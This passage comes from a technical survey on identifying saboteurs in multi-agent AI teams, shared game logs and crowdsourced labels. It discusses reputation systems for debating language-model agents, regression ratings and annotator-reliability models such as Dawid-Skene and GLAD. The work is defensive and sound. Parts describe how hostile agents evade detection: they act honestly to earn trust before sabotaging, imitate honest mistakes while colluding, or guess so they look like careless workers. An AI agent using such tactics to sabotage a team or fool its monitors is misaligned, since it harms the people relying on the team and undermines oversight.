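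The reward runs from −1 to 1 depending on the quality of the team's answer, and η is the learning rate. All five agents receive the same reward, so any difference between their scores comes from the contribution term. The system calculates that term in one of two ways, and neither relies on team results alone.

When the agents answer independently, the system uses Shapley values. It can get the missing team scores without running the agents again by combining the answers of any subset of agents and grading the result. This is possible only because each agent's answer was recorded. The benefit was modest. The share of fully correct answers was 3.6 percentage points higher than with equal weights on school mathematics problems, and 5.75 points higher on harder ones.

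When the agents talk, a separate language model reads the conversation and judges each agent's contribution. Ebrahimi and colleagues report gains of 6 to 30 points across all models and tasks, although their results include one loss of 7 points. On the school mathematics problems, a simple majority vote beat the credibility scores even though most of the agents were hostile. The hostile agents occasionally switched to the correct answer during the discussion, perhaps because honest agents persuaded them. The scores also depended heavily on the judge, and replacing it with a weaker model cut the best accuracy on these problems by 54%.

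In *SentinelNet*, Feng and Pan (2025) train a detector to score the agents' messages instead of using the team's result. In teams with five honest and three hostile agents, it classified 86% to 92% of agents correctly, depending on the set of questions. It wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of hostile ones. These results fall short of the "near-perfect" detection claimed in the abstract. Feng and Pan argue that the detector would resist attackers who imitate good answers or introduce errors gradually, but they did not test this.

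Some of the newest work considers agents that change their behaviour. *MiniRep* (2026) bases its reputation scores for debating agents on an analysis of how such agents could attack, because a good record may not predict later behaviour if agents can adapt or coordinate. In a simulation for *DART* (2026), three malicious agents joined 19 honest ones and behaved well until round 30, which gave them time to earn trust. The system isolated all three without flagging any honest agent. It computes anomaly scores for individual pieces of work, so it had much more information than team results would provide. At least one of the three also corrupted all of its work once it began sabotaging, which is far easier to notice than occasional sabotage.

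## When can team scores not separate a saboteur from a teammate?

More games would remove the errors in a contribution score that come from chance, but other errors would remain however long the log became. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. In many logs, a player's effect on the team is not identifiable, even if everyone behaves the same way in every game and nobody tries to manipulate the score.

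### The log as a set of equations

Under Bonhomme's additive model, the invented cooking log becomes four equations. The ones and zeros below form the log's participation matrix, which records who played in each game.

| Game | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee | Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In symbols, y = Aα + ε, where y is the list of scores, A is the matrix, α is the list of individual effects and ε is chance. A player's effect is identifiable exactly when some weighted combination of the rows cancels every other player's effect but not their own. Adding games 2 and 3 and subtracting game 1 cancels Ana's and Ben's effects and leaves twice Dee's, so the regression estimated Dee's effect as (5 + 1 − 8)/2 = −1.

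Bonhomme gives this condition and a simple way to apply it, starting with people who sometimes work alone. In an example with five workers, workers 3 and 5 have solo results. We can then work out worker 4's effect from the team of workers 3 and 4, worker 2's from a team of workers 2, 4 and 5, and worker 1's from a team of workers 1 and 2.

Nobody cooks alone in the invented log, so we can separate the players' effects only because Ana, Ben and Dee each played with the other two. Without game 1, every remaining game includes Dee. Adding any amount to Dee's effect and subtracting it from everyone else's would then leave all three scores unchanged, so Dee could be a saboteur with strong partners or a good cook with weak ones. The same ambiguity arises whenever the players fall into two groups and every game pairs one member of each, as when every game pairs a person with an AI program. We could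 use the scores from those games to rank the people against each other and the programs against each other, but not to tell whether a person or a program was responsible for the team's lost soups.

If the kitchen has an unknown baseline and every team is the same size, team scores show only the differences between players, as in the earlier example with bonuses and penalties. We can then tell from the log that Dee is 7 soups below Ana and 3 below Ben and Cal, but an honest novice in a pool of experts could be just as far behind.

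### Partners who are rarely apart

Two players who appear in exactly the same games have identical columns in the matrix, so the log determines only the sum of their effects. This happens to every player when identities are used only once, since 100 two-player games then give 100 scores for 200 unknown effects.

Partners who are nearly always together cause a milder form of the problem. Sports analysts have long faced it in adjusted plus-minus, a rating that tries to separate a player from teammates and opponents. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the method for basketball. The analyst cuts each game into stints, periods in which the same ten players stay on the court. Each stint becomes a row of data, with +1 in the column of each home player on the court, −1 in the column of each visitor, and the home team's margin as the score. A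 regression then finds the ratings that best reproduce the margins. Because coaches use the same line-ups again and again, many columns are almost linear combinations of others. The estimates are right on average but vary so much that individual ratings are unreliable.

*Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) illustrates the instability with a toy example. Five players, A to E, appear in five line-ups of three. A always plays with B, and B plays only one minute without A, which the team loses by two points. The regression rates A at 2 and B at 0. If the team had lost that minute by one point, the regression would have rated both players at 1.

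Real leagues contain similar pairs. *A Regression-based Adjusted Plus-Minus Statistic for NHL Players* (2010) rated ice hockey players over three seasons in which Daniel Sedin spent 92% of his playing time with his twin brother, Henrik. The twins had the largest standard errors of any regular players, about 0.33 goals per hour of play, compared with 0.18 for the skater with the smallest. The model attributed most of their attacking success to Henrik and most of their defensive success to Daniel, which looked odd given their records. All ten skaters with the smallest errors had played for at least two teams during the period, so the regression could compare their results with different teammates.

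### What regularisation repairs

The usual remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large ratings. The analyst chooses the ratings that minimise

Σ (score − predicted score)² + λ Σ (rating)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As Jacobs explains, the penalty guarantees a single solution whatever the line-ups. It is equivalent to assuming in advance that each player's effect is probably close to zero.

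A ridge penalty can turn implausible ratings into plausible ones. In *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, Macdonald (2012) looked at power plays, when one team has more players on the ice. Without the ridge penalty, the star forward Pavel Datsyuk had a negative attacking rating, while Nicklas Lidstrom, with whom he had spent 90% of his power-play time, had an implausible rating near 4 goals per hour. The ridge penalty raised Datsyuk's rating and lowered Lidstrom's. Ridge ratings were also generally more consistent from year to year. Macdonald could check the ratings against the players' reputations, but an analyst looking for an unknown saboteur has no such check.

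The ridge penalty adds no information about who did what. If two players are always together, the predictions depend only on the sum of their ratings, and for a given sum the penalty is smallest when the ratings are equal. *Plus-Minus Player Ratings for Soccer* (2017) defends equal ratings as intuitively correct for two central defenders who are never apart. But if a cook adds 5 points and a permanent partner takes away 3, ridge regression would rate each at about 1, which hides the sabotage and underrates the good cook.

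Ridge regression also makes saboteurs with short records look average. *Hockey Player Performance via Regularized Logistic Regression* (2015) describes the penalty as a pull towards a model in which individual players make little difference, unless there is good evidence otherwise. If the teammates' effects are known, a player's ridge rating after n games is the unpenalised estimate multiplied by n/(n + λ). With a penalty of λ = 10, a player who lowers the team's score by 8 points a game is rated −1.3 after two games and −6.4 after forty. This protects honest players who have had two unlucky games, but it also means missing a saboteur who has played only two.

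If such players are left out of the regression, the model may attribute their effects to regular teammates, because their games are still in the log. *Dummy RAPM* (Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner, 2026) tested a correction on 16 seasons of professional basketball by recording how many excluded players each side had on court. The typical error in predicting a game's margin fell only slightly, from 12.90 to 12.86 points, but it fell in 13 of the 16 seasons. Even with this correction and the line-ups that actually played, the model explained only about 18% of the variation in margins.

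### A saboteur and a victim with the same record

So far the obstacle has been a log that lacks some useful combination of players. The log in the next example includes every possible pair of four players, T, a, b and s. Each player keeps the same name throughout, and the scores have no random variation. Every pair scores 10, except T with s, which scores 0.

| Player | Average score with the player | Average score without | Exchange Value |
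|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6.67 | 10 | −3.33 |
| s | 6.67 | 10 | −3.33 |
| a | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| b | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

Suppose a saboteur s cooks well with a and b but ruins every game with a victim T. The games that T and s play with a and b all score 10, and the game between T and s scores 0, so T and s get the same score. No formula based only on this log can tell them apart, because swapping their names leaves the log unchanged. The analyst would have the same log if T were the saboteur and s the victim. Any rule that uses only this log must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and if that answer is a single culprit, it is wrong in one of them. Choosing between T and s at random would be right half the time, and no other way of accusing one player can do better on average across the two cases. Accusing both always catches the saboteur but also always condemns the victim.

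Repeating the six games a thousand times would not help, and neither would adding solo games or larger teams, provided that T and s are equally good cooks whenever the other is absent. Swapping T and s then never changes a team's score, because a team with both keeps the same members and a team with only one of them scores the same with the other. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that two players with this property always receive equal Exchange Values, just as they receive equal Shapley Values. The property seems fair for sharing credit, but here it means that Exchange Values cannot distinguish the saboteur from the victim. EV-Clustering cannot distinguish them either, since it uses the same team scores.

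An additive model fits these results badly, which is at least a clue. The best fit gives T and s effects of 1.67 each and a and b effects of 6.67 each. It predicts 3.3 points for T with s, who scored 0, and 13.3 for a with b, who scored 10. Josephs and Upton handle such cases by adding a column to the matrix for every pair, so that a pair can have an effect beyond those of its members. The analyst could then record a loss of 10 for the pair T and s. This describes the log correctly but does not assign the loss to either player, and a pool of 100 players would need 4,950 of these columns.

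Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, gives a more general reason why calculation cannot divide the blame. When two causes jointly produce an effect, it can be split between them in any proportion, even if the analyst knows what would have happened without either one or without both. Weitze therefore recommends reporting the smallest and largest share that each cause could have. In the kitchen, T and s lose 10 points together, but neither lowers the score with any other partner, so each player's share of the loss could be anything from 0 to 10 points.

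Weitze points out that one choice can be best even when the range of possible shares is wide. For example, a developer who wants clean training data can discard the single recording of T with s and keep the other five, without deciding who was at fault.

### Honest players who clash

T and s could also both be honest. Suppose T always walks clockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen and s always walks anticlockwise, while a and b adapt to whoever they meet. T and s collide throughout their game and serve nothing. The log is the same as before, but no player is a saboteur.

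In a larger pool, clashing conventions can make a whole group look hostile. Suppose 70 players walk clockwise and 30 anticlockwise, nobody adapts, and every pair plays once. Pairs with the same habit score 10 and mixed pairs score 0. The Exchange Values are 1.24 for each majority player and −2.89 for each minority player. A developer who copied only players with positive values would exclude 30 competent players just because they were outnumbered.

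Targeted sabotage is much less visible. In a pool of 100 where everyone plays everyone once, a saboteur with one victim spoils one of their 99 games, and both players get an Exchange Value of −0.10. With ten victims, the saboteur's value falls to −1.01 while each victim's is −0.08, so the saboteur and a victim no longer have interchangeable records. However, ten saboteurs who all targeted the same innocent player, perhaps to frame that player, would produce the same log. To blame the one player rather than the ten, the analyst has to assume that sabotage is rare.

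### How many games are needed

Even when sabotage affects team scores in a distinct way, random variation can obscure the effect. Suppose a saboteur lowers the team's score by d points on average, and the score otherwise varies from game to game with a standard deviation of σ, partly because partners vary. After n games, a player's average score has a standard error of σ/√n.

Testing 100 honest players at the usual 5% level would produce about five false accusations. A strict correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of suspects, so that each honest player has only a 0.05% chance of being accused. The analyst then accuses a player only if their average is at least 3.29 standard errors below that of the pool. For a 90% chance of catching a saboteur, the saboteur's true average must lie another 1.28 standard errors lower. The harm d must therefore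 be at least 4.57 standard errors, which gives

n ≥ (4.57σ/d)², or roughly (5σ/d)²

with a small allowance for uncertainty about σ and the pool's average. If the players cook in pairs, each game counts towards two players' records, so 100 players need 50n games in total.

| Harm in a sabotaged game | Share of games sabotaged | Games per player | Games in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the noise (d = σ) | All | 25 | 1,250 |
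| A fifth of the noise (d = σ/5) | All | 625 | 31,250 |
| Equal to the noise (d = σ) | One in ten | 2,500 | 125,000 |

The part-time saboteur in the last row lowers the average by only d/10, so the required number of games rises a hundredfold. Even the first row requires far more games than the human cooking data contain. The formula also underestimates the number needed because it assumes random partners and steady behaviour.

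In basketball, the model that Watts and colleagues tested had a typical error of about 12.9 points per game. If final margins were the only evidence, it would take about 1,040 games, or nearly 13 full seasons, to find which of 100 players was secretly lowering their team's margin by 2 points a game. Analysts can do better because they can also compare line-ups within a game, using stints (stretches of play without substitutions).

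Using a less noisy outcome can greatly reduce the number of games needed. Macdonald replaced goals with shots, which are about ten times as common, and the standard error of the forward Alex Ovechkin's attacking rating fell from 0.18 to 0.07. Getting the same improvement from goals alone would take six to seven times as much data. But the new measure can miss some kinds of sabotage. Macdonald acknowledges that shot counts don't reflect shooting ability, so a saboteur who took plenty of shots and missed on purpose would get a good rating.

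### How many of the accused are guilty

A test that is rarely wrong about any one player can still be wrong about most of the players it flags. Suppose that 2 of 100 players are saboteurs, and that a test catches 95% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 5% of honest players. On average it flags 1.9 saboteurs and 4.9 honest players, so only 28% of those flagged are saboteurs. If 20 of the 100 were saboteurs, the same test would flag 19 of them and 4 honest players, and 83% of those flagged would be saboteurs. The analyst seldom knows how many saboteurs there are.

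The strict threshold in the previous calculation largely solves this problem. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05% and a 90% chance of detection, the test flags 1.8 saboteurs and 0.05 honest players on average, so about 97% of those flagged are guilty. Achieving both rates requires long records. Flagging suspects with a looser threshold and retesting them in new games would take fewer games, but offline data allow no new ones. Splitting the existing log in half leaves fewer games for each test.

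Both calculations assume that honest players get low scores only by chance. A victim like T gets a low score because of the saboteur, and a longer log makes the test more certain to flag them both. If each of the two saboteurs has one such victim, the strict test flags 1.8 saboteurs and 1.8 victims on average, and the share of flagged players who are saboteurs drops from 97% to 49%. When the list is used to choose training data, a false alarm discards some useful recordings. The harm is much greater if a company uses the same list to dismiss people or withhold their pay.

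### The economists' version of the problem

Economists studying pay ask a similar question: whether any pay scheme can make everyone on a team work properly when the employer can observe what the team produces but not how hard each member works. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this as a free-rider problem, in which each member gains by leaving the effort to others.

Suppose two cooks share their soups equally. If one slacks off, the team makes one fewer soup, and the slacker saves effort worth 0.8 of a soup. The team would be better off if the cook worked, but the slacker loses only half a soup and comes out ahead. To deter slacking, the sharing rule must cut the slacker's share by at least 0.8 of a soup when a soup is missing. Since nobody knows who slacked, it must cut both cooks' shares by that much, which takes away at least 1.6 soups in total when only one is missing.

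*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, proves the general result that no scheme that always pays out exactly what the team produces can make the most efficient level of effort an equilibrium, in which no member gains by changing their own effort. The proof relies on the same ambiguity as the example of T and s. Any member could have caused a given fall in output, so the scheme can deter one member only by punishing all of them.

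One solution is to pay each member a fixed bonus if output reaches the target and nothing otherwise, and to let someone outside the team keep the rest. Holmstrom saw running such schemes as a role for a firm's owner, and as one reason why firms whose owners and workers are partly separate may have an advantage over partnerships.

This pay scheme deters a shirker without revealing who it is. It would work poorly against a saboteur, who wants the team to fail and could deprive every teammate of the bonus by spoiling one soup. No pay scheme can influence players whose games are already in the log.

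### Observations that would settle the matter

The extra data needed depend on which limit applies. If effects add up and two partners always play together, one of them has to play games without the other, preferably many. If all teams are the same size, a player whose effect is already known, such as a program that the developer planted in the log, can fix the zero point for everyone linked to that player through shared games. If players have one-time identities, lasting pseudonyms would let the analyst link each player's games without learning real names.

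Only evidence that bears differently on T and s can help tell them apart. *Mediated Partnerships* (2010) makes a related point about incentives, that there must be some pattern of group behaviour under which the results can statistically clear an individual. A mediator can then use different patterns to expose different kinds of misconduct. In the kitchen, an organiser could put T behind a counter where T cannot block anyone. If games with s still scored 0, T could not have caused the failure by blocking. An analyst with a fixed log cannot arrange this, but a log that covers several kitchen layouts may already contain such games.

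Measuring output in several ways can also help to some extent. *Joint Production in Teams* studies payment schemes that pay out everything, make efficient work an equilibrium and limit members' losses. It proves that such a scheme generically exists if and only if the number of separate output measures is greater than T/(n − 1), where T is the total number of tasks on which members choose their effort and n is the number of members. Five cooks with two tasks each give 10/4, or 2.5, so three measures would be enough, for example onions delivered, soups cooked and dishes served. "Generically" allows exceptions, such as two cooks with interchangeable roles, because exchanging their names still changes nothing if the log does not record who was supposed to deliver the onions.

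Teammates' reports would distinguish T from s only if a third player was present, since T and s could each blame the other. The most direct evidence is the recording of their game, if the log includes one. The scores narrow the search from six recordings to one, which a person can watch in a few minutes. However, someone who sees T and s collide may still be unable to tell sabotage from incompatible habits.

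## How are hostile annotators found when the true labels are unknown?

A set of labels contains a separate answer from every annotator, unlike a team score. The analyst can therefore compare annotators item by item and use their agreement in place of the unknown true labels.

The simplest check is how often an annotator agrees with the majority. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, researchers paid eight workers to label each post as for Brexit, against it or neither. Several prolific workers had not read the posts. The hiring platform's approval ratings had not screened them out, partly because many employers there are reluctant to reject bad work. The researchers flagged anyone who matched the majority of the other seven workers less than 25% of the time, discarded their labels and had the posts labelled again.

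A worker who picked one of the three labels at random would match the majority about a third of the time, and one who always chose "neither", the most common label, would match it much more often, so both could pass this check. The check also counts every worker's vote equally, including those of any saboteurs.

### Guessing the labels and rating the annotators in turn

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a method that weights annotators by their estimated reliability. They had medical records in mind, where observers make errors and nobody knows the correct entry. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to give each answer for each true label. For example, a fairly good annotator of online messages might have this one:

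| Answer | Message is safe | Message is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| "Unsafe" | 0.1 | 0.8 |

A spammer's two columns are identical because the spammer's answer does not depend on the message. An annotator who consistently reverses the labels has the large numbers in the wrong cells.

The analyst knows neither the matrices nor the labels, so the procedure alternates between them:

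1. Guess the label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each annotator gave each answer for each label. This gives the confusion matrices and the frequency of each label.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each item. The probability of label k is proportional to the frequency of k times the product, over all annotators, of the probability of the answer they gave if k is true.
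4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, now counting each guess in proportion to its probability.

Suppose annotators A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both answers are equally common. A says yes, and B and C say no. A's answer multiplies the odds of yes by 9, and B's multiplies them by 1/4. C is usually wrong, so C's "no" multiplies them by 7/3. The combined odds are 9 × 1/4 × 7/3 = 5.25, so yes has a probability of 84% even though the majority said no.

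Dawid and Skene's method usually improves on a majority vote. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, it reduced the error rates on three datasets labelled by paid workers from 34.9% to 30.0%, from 21.3% to 12.0% and from 10.3% to 7.3%.

The method assumes that each annotator behaves the same way on every item with the same true label, and that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. The alternation can settle on a poor solution if the first guess is bad, and a majority vote is a bad first guess when many annotators are hostile. With ten possible labels, each confusion matrix has 90 free entries, too many to estimate from a short record.

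### Hard items and negative skill

Honest annotators make more mistakes on some items than on others. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty to the model and reduced each annotator to a single number. In their model, GLAD, the probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's expertise and β, which is always positive, is larger for easier items. Expertise can be negative. An annotator with a strongly negative α can tell the two labels apart very well but gives the wrong one, out of malice or because of a consistent misunderstanding.

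| Annotator | Right on an easy item (β = 1) | Right on a hard item (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and honest (α = 2) | 88% | 55% |
| Guessing (α = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Skilled and reversed (α = −2) | 12% | 45% |

Honest annotators make most of their mistakes on hard items, while annotators who reverse their labels make most of theirs on easy ones. Mistakes on items that everyone else finds easy are therefore stronger evidence of reversal than the total number of mistakes.

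In a simulation with 50 annotators and equal numbers of easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper describes 25 good annotators for every bad one, but a majority vote would then almost never be wrong, so there were probably 25 bad annotators for every good one.

Whitehill and colleagues also tested GLAD against artificial adversaries. They collected 3,572 labels from 20 workers who judged whether smiles in photographs showed real enjoyment, then added up to 750 labels from artificial annotators who tended to give the opposite of the true answer. Majority voting became much less accurate. GLAD assigned the adversaries negative expertise, which in effect reversed their labels, and stayed accurate.

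Hostile labels made up at most about 17% of the total. GLAD also assumed beforehand that annotators' expertise follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives each annotator a 16% chance of being reversed before the analyst has seen any labels. A small example shows why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

### Three annotators and two explanations

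Suppose three annotators, A, B and C, independently answer many thousands of yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. For an annotator with accuracy p, let a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses at random and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Then a is 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and −0.4 for C.

Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. The share of questions on which they agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals the product of their a values:

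| Pair | Agree | Disagree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 34% | 66% | −0.32 |
| B and C | 38% | 62% | −0.24 |

An analyst who has only the answers can calculate these differences but does not know the accuracies behind them. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, recover each annotator's reliability by combining three pairs so that the other two annotators cancel out. For A,

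a² = (0.48 × −0.32) / −0.24 = 0.64

so A's value is either 0.8 or −0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 or −0.6 for B, and 0.4 or −0.4 for C. The signs are linked, because A and B mostly agree with each other and mostly disagree with C. That leaves two explanations:

| Annotator | Accuracy if A and B are honest | Accuracy if A and B are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 |

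With two possible labels, swapping every true answer and replacing every annotator's accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of each pattern of answers unchanged. The original and swapped explanations therefore fit the data equally well, and neither more questions nor a better statistic can tell them apart. The cooking game had the same kind of problem, since exchanging the roles of victim and saboteur left the log unchanged. With K possible labels, there are K! such explanations, one for each way of renaming the labels, so five labels give 120.

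The usual way to tell honest annotators from hostile ones is to assume that honest annotators outnumber those who systematically give reversed answers. Bonald and Combes assume instead that the annotators' a values, each equal to twice the annotator's accuracy minus one, have a positive sum. Suppose that two honest but weak annotators are right 60% of the time and a skilled liar is right 10% of the time. Their a values are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, which sum to −0.4. A headcount correctly favours the two honest annotators, but the sum rule would treat the liar as an expert who is right 90% of the time. When one excellent annotator outweighs two weak liars, the sum rule is correct and the headcount is wrong. The analyst cannot check either assumption from the labels alone.

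### Larger crowds

With more annotators, each entry in the table of pairwise differences is still the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so the table has rank one. Its leading eigenvector gives these numbers, up to scale and sign. Methods that use this fact are called spectral methods.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues used the eigenvector to rank annotators and weight their votes in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013). They suggest choosing the eigenvector's sign by assuming that most annotators do better than chance. Their method needs no initial guess at the labels, and its results gave Dawid and Skene's procedure a better starting point than a majority vote did.

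Spectral methods do not always work well on real labels. In the comparison in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, an early spectral method that describes each annotator by a single accuracy did worse than a majority vote on all three datasets, with error rates of 43.0%, 27.8% and 49.1%. It was designed for data in which every annotator labels every item. Such data are rare, but the second dataset, which consists of bird photographs, meets this condition. The method may have done poorly there because a single accuracy is too crude a description of people who mistake one species for another more often than the reverse.

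Bonald and Combes proved how many items any method needs. To estimate reliability to within ε, the number grows with 1/(a⁴ε²), where a reflects the skill of the three most informative annotators, so halving their skill can require 16 times as many items. To determine the signs, which distinguish honest annotators from hostile ones, the number grows with n/(a²b²), where n is the number of annotators and b is the sum of their a values. The signs are therefore hardest to determine when honest and hostile skill nearly cancel out. In the proof, two honest annotators and two hostile ones are equally skilled, and only the answers of many others who are nearly guessing can show which pair is honest. Sparse data make both tasks harder because annotators have fewer questions in common. If each annotator answers one question in ten, a given pair shares only one in a hundred.

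### Why a liar is more useful than a guesser

An analyst who knows that an annotator is usually wrong can reverse that annotator's answers. Some methods for training reward models also use this idea. A guesser's answers are useless whether or not they are reversed. The table below shows how often the combined answer is correct as C's accuracy varies, with A's accuracy fixed at 0.9 and B's at 0.8.

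| C's accuracy | Majority vote | Best combination, if accuracies are known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 79.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.1 | 74.6% | 95.4% |

As C lies more consistently, the best combination of the annotators' labels becomes more accurate, even though the majority vote gets worse. When C guesses, the analyst can do no better than follow A alone.

A guesser also makes it harder to rate the honest annotators. If C guesses, C's agreement with A and with B is zero, and the formula for A becomes zero divided by zero. The analyst knows only that A's and B's values multiply to 0.48, which fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 0.98 and 0.75. If C were a liar instead, the analyst could work out both A's and B's accuracies.

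In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016), Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues found the same symmetry in experiments. They added simulated annotators to two medical datasets and scored each annotator by how hard their labels were to predict from everyone else's. Annotators who flipped half of their labels scored highest, and an annotator who flipped 90% scored about the same as one who flipped 10%. A high score therefore indicates useless labels rather than hostile ones, and a saboteur who lies consistently could score as low as an honest expert.

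If saboteurs act alone and know that the analyst uses methods for finding hostile annotators, their best strategy is to guess, but guessing makes them look the same as careless workers. Consistent lying is also less informative when there are many labels. A liar who picks at random among the wrong answers to a question with ten options rules out only one of them.

### Colluders

Colluders break the assumption of independent errors, and the formulas can mistake their agreement for skill.

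Suppose A and B are as before, but C and D now copy one shared answer, which is right 60% of the time. C and D always agree, so the difference for this pair is 1. Each of them has a difference of 0.16 with A and 0.12 with B. Bonald and Combes's algorithm rates each annotator by comparing them with the two others whose answers are most strongly related to each other. For A and B, those two are C and D. With unlimited data, the algorithm would put A's accuracy at 58% and B's at 56%, when the true figures are 90% and 80%. It would put both colluders at 60%, above the honest annotators.

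In the same data, comparing A with B and C gives A a value of 0.8, but comparing A with C and D gives 0.16. Every comparison would give the same result if errors were independent, so the mismatch is a warning sign. Parisi and colleagues describe this inconsistency for larger groups. They prove that a cartel whose members all aim for the same false labelling adds a second pattern to the table of agreements, which then has rank two. Their weighted vote resists a small cartel better than a majority vote does, but not one that grows too large.

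Honest annotators can also make the same mistakes, for example because they had the same training. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* describes methods that group annotators whose answers are correlated, then combine each group's answers into one before estimating the true labels. This limits a group's influence without having to determine whether its members are hostile.

Workers can now collude without communicating if they put the same questions to the same language model. Tools that detect machine-written text cannot help when the answer is a choice from a list. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) develops a score for this case. The score builds on peer prediction, which rewards workers for answers that carry information about other workers' answers, and it accounts for the agreement that a shared model produces.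 The paper proves conditions under which the score works and reports that it reliably detected low-effort cheating in real datasets. Sabotage differs from low-effort cheating because a saboteur may put a great deal of effort into wrong answers.

### Looking for annotators who do not fit

If collusion leaves a pattern that independent annotators would not produce, the analyst can search for the annotators responsible. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* does this using the rate at which each pair of annotators agrees. An honest annotator's confusion matrix has K² entries for K labels, and the annotator's rates of agreement with everyone else depend linearly on these entries. The honest annotators' columns in the agreement table therefore lie in a space of at most K² dimensions. The algorithm looks for columns that are linear combinations of one another and uses these relationships to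 split the annotators into two groups.

This method works only if there are more than K² honest annotators with distinct patterns of error, where K is the number of possible labels, because any K² columns fit into a space of K² dimensions. Yes-or-no questions therefore require at least five honest annotators, and questions with ten labels require at least 101. The honest annotators must also do better than chance and make independent errors. The saboteurs may collude in any way, as long as they do not base their answers on those of the honest annotators.

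Because of the reversal symmetry, the analyst still needs an honest majority or one trusted annotator to tell which group is honest. With a trusted annotator, the saboteurs can be in the majority. For example, with 60 annotators and three labels, ten honest annotators would be enough in principle, even if the other 50 were saboteurs.

The method has not been proven to find hostile annotators, and its results in simulations depended on how the saboteurs behaved. In one test with 60 annotators, colluders gave the same wrong answer on some items and the correct answer on the rest, and the algorithm identified them almost perfectly. In a second test, colluders again shared wrong answers on some items but made ordinary, independent mistakes on the others. When these colluders made up 30% of the annotators and corrupted only a small share of the items, the algorithm put everyone in the same group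 and detected nobody. A careful attacker would have good reason to imitate honest error in this way.

The final labels were often accurate even when the algorithm sorted some annotators wrongly. One reason may be that it combines the suspects' labels into a single answer for each item instead of discarding them. It counts this combined answer as one more annotator, so a large hostile group has only one vote.

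### Trusted ratings instead of a majority

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) drops the assumption that most workers are reliable. Workers rate the quality of items, and a manager wants to select the best ones. Only a fraction α of the workers needs to be reliable. The others can collude and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave. To compensate, the manager has to rate a small number of items personally.

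The method depends on reliable workers ranking items in roughly the same way, so that they form a cluster containing at least a fraction α of the workforce. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, or five if a fifth of the workers are reliable, and the manager can compare each cluster's rankings with a few trusted ratings. Two workers may have rated hardly any of the same items, so the algorithm first looks for a simple structure that many workers share and uses it to estimate which items each worker would have ranked highest.

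Trusted ratings are necessary whenever reliable workers are a minority. Saboteurs could copy the reliable workers' pattern of ratings exactly but apply it to a shuffled list of items. The two groups would then look equally consistent, and only outside knowledge of some items could show which group was right.

A small amount of outside knowledge can strongly favor one explanation over the other. In the example of A, B and C, if the analyst checks one question and finds that A answered it correctly, the odds of the explanation in which A is honest, relative to the reversed one, increase by a factor of nine. A second correct answer brings the factor to 81.

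For a selection of the top fraction β of items, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that the average quality is at most ε below the best possible. The costs are as follows, leaving out constants and, for the manager, a logarithmic factor:

- each worker rates 1/(βα³ε⁴) items
- the manager rates 1/(βε²) items

The number of ratings needed from each worker and from the manager doesn't depend on the size of the workforce, provided there are about as many items as workers. If a fifth of the workers are reliable and the manager wants the top tenth of items to within 0.1, the formulas give 12.5 million ratings per worker and 1,000 for the manager. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per worker could probably be lower, whereas the manager's is close to the minimum. The result is best read as proof that a reliable majority is not essential, rather than as a guide to how many ratings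 to collect in practice.

The guarantee covers the quality of the chosen items but doesn't identify the saboteurs, some of whom may have given good ratings. It also requires the organiser to assign items to workers at random, which an analyst cannot do with data that has already been collected. If the items survive, the analyst can still add trusted labels without further input from the original annotators. GLAD can use these labels by treating them as known.

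### Lies about particular items

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that an annotator has the same error rates on all items with the same true label. A saboteur who mislabels only the photographs of one politician violates this assumption, and may still have good overall accuracy.

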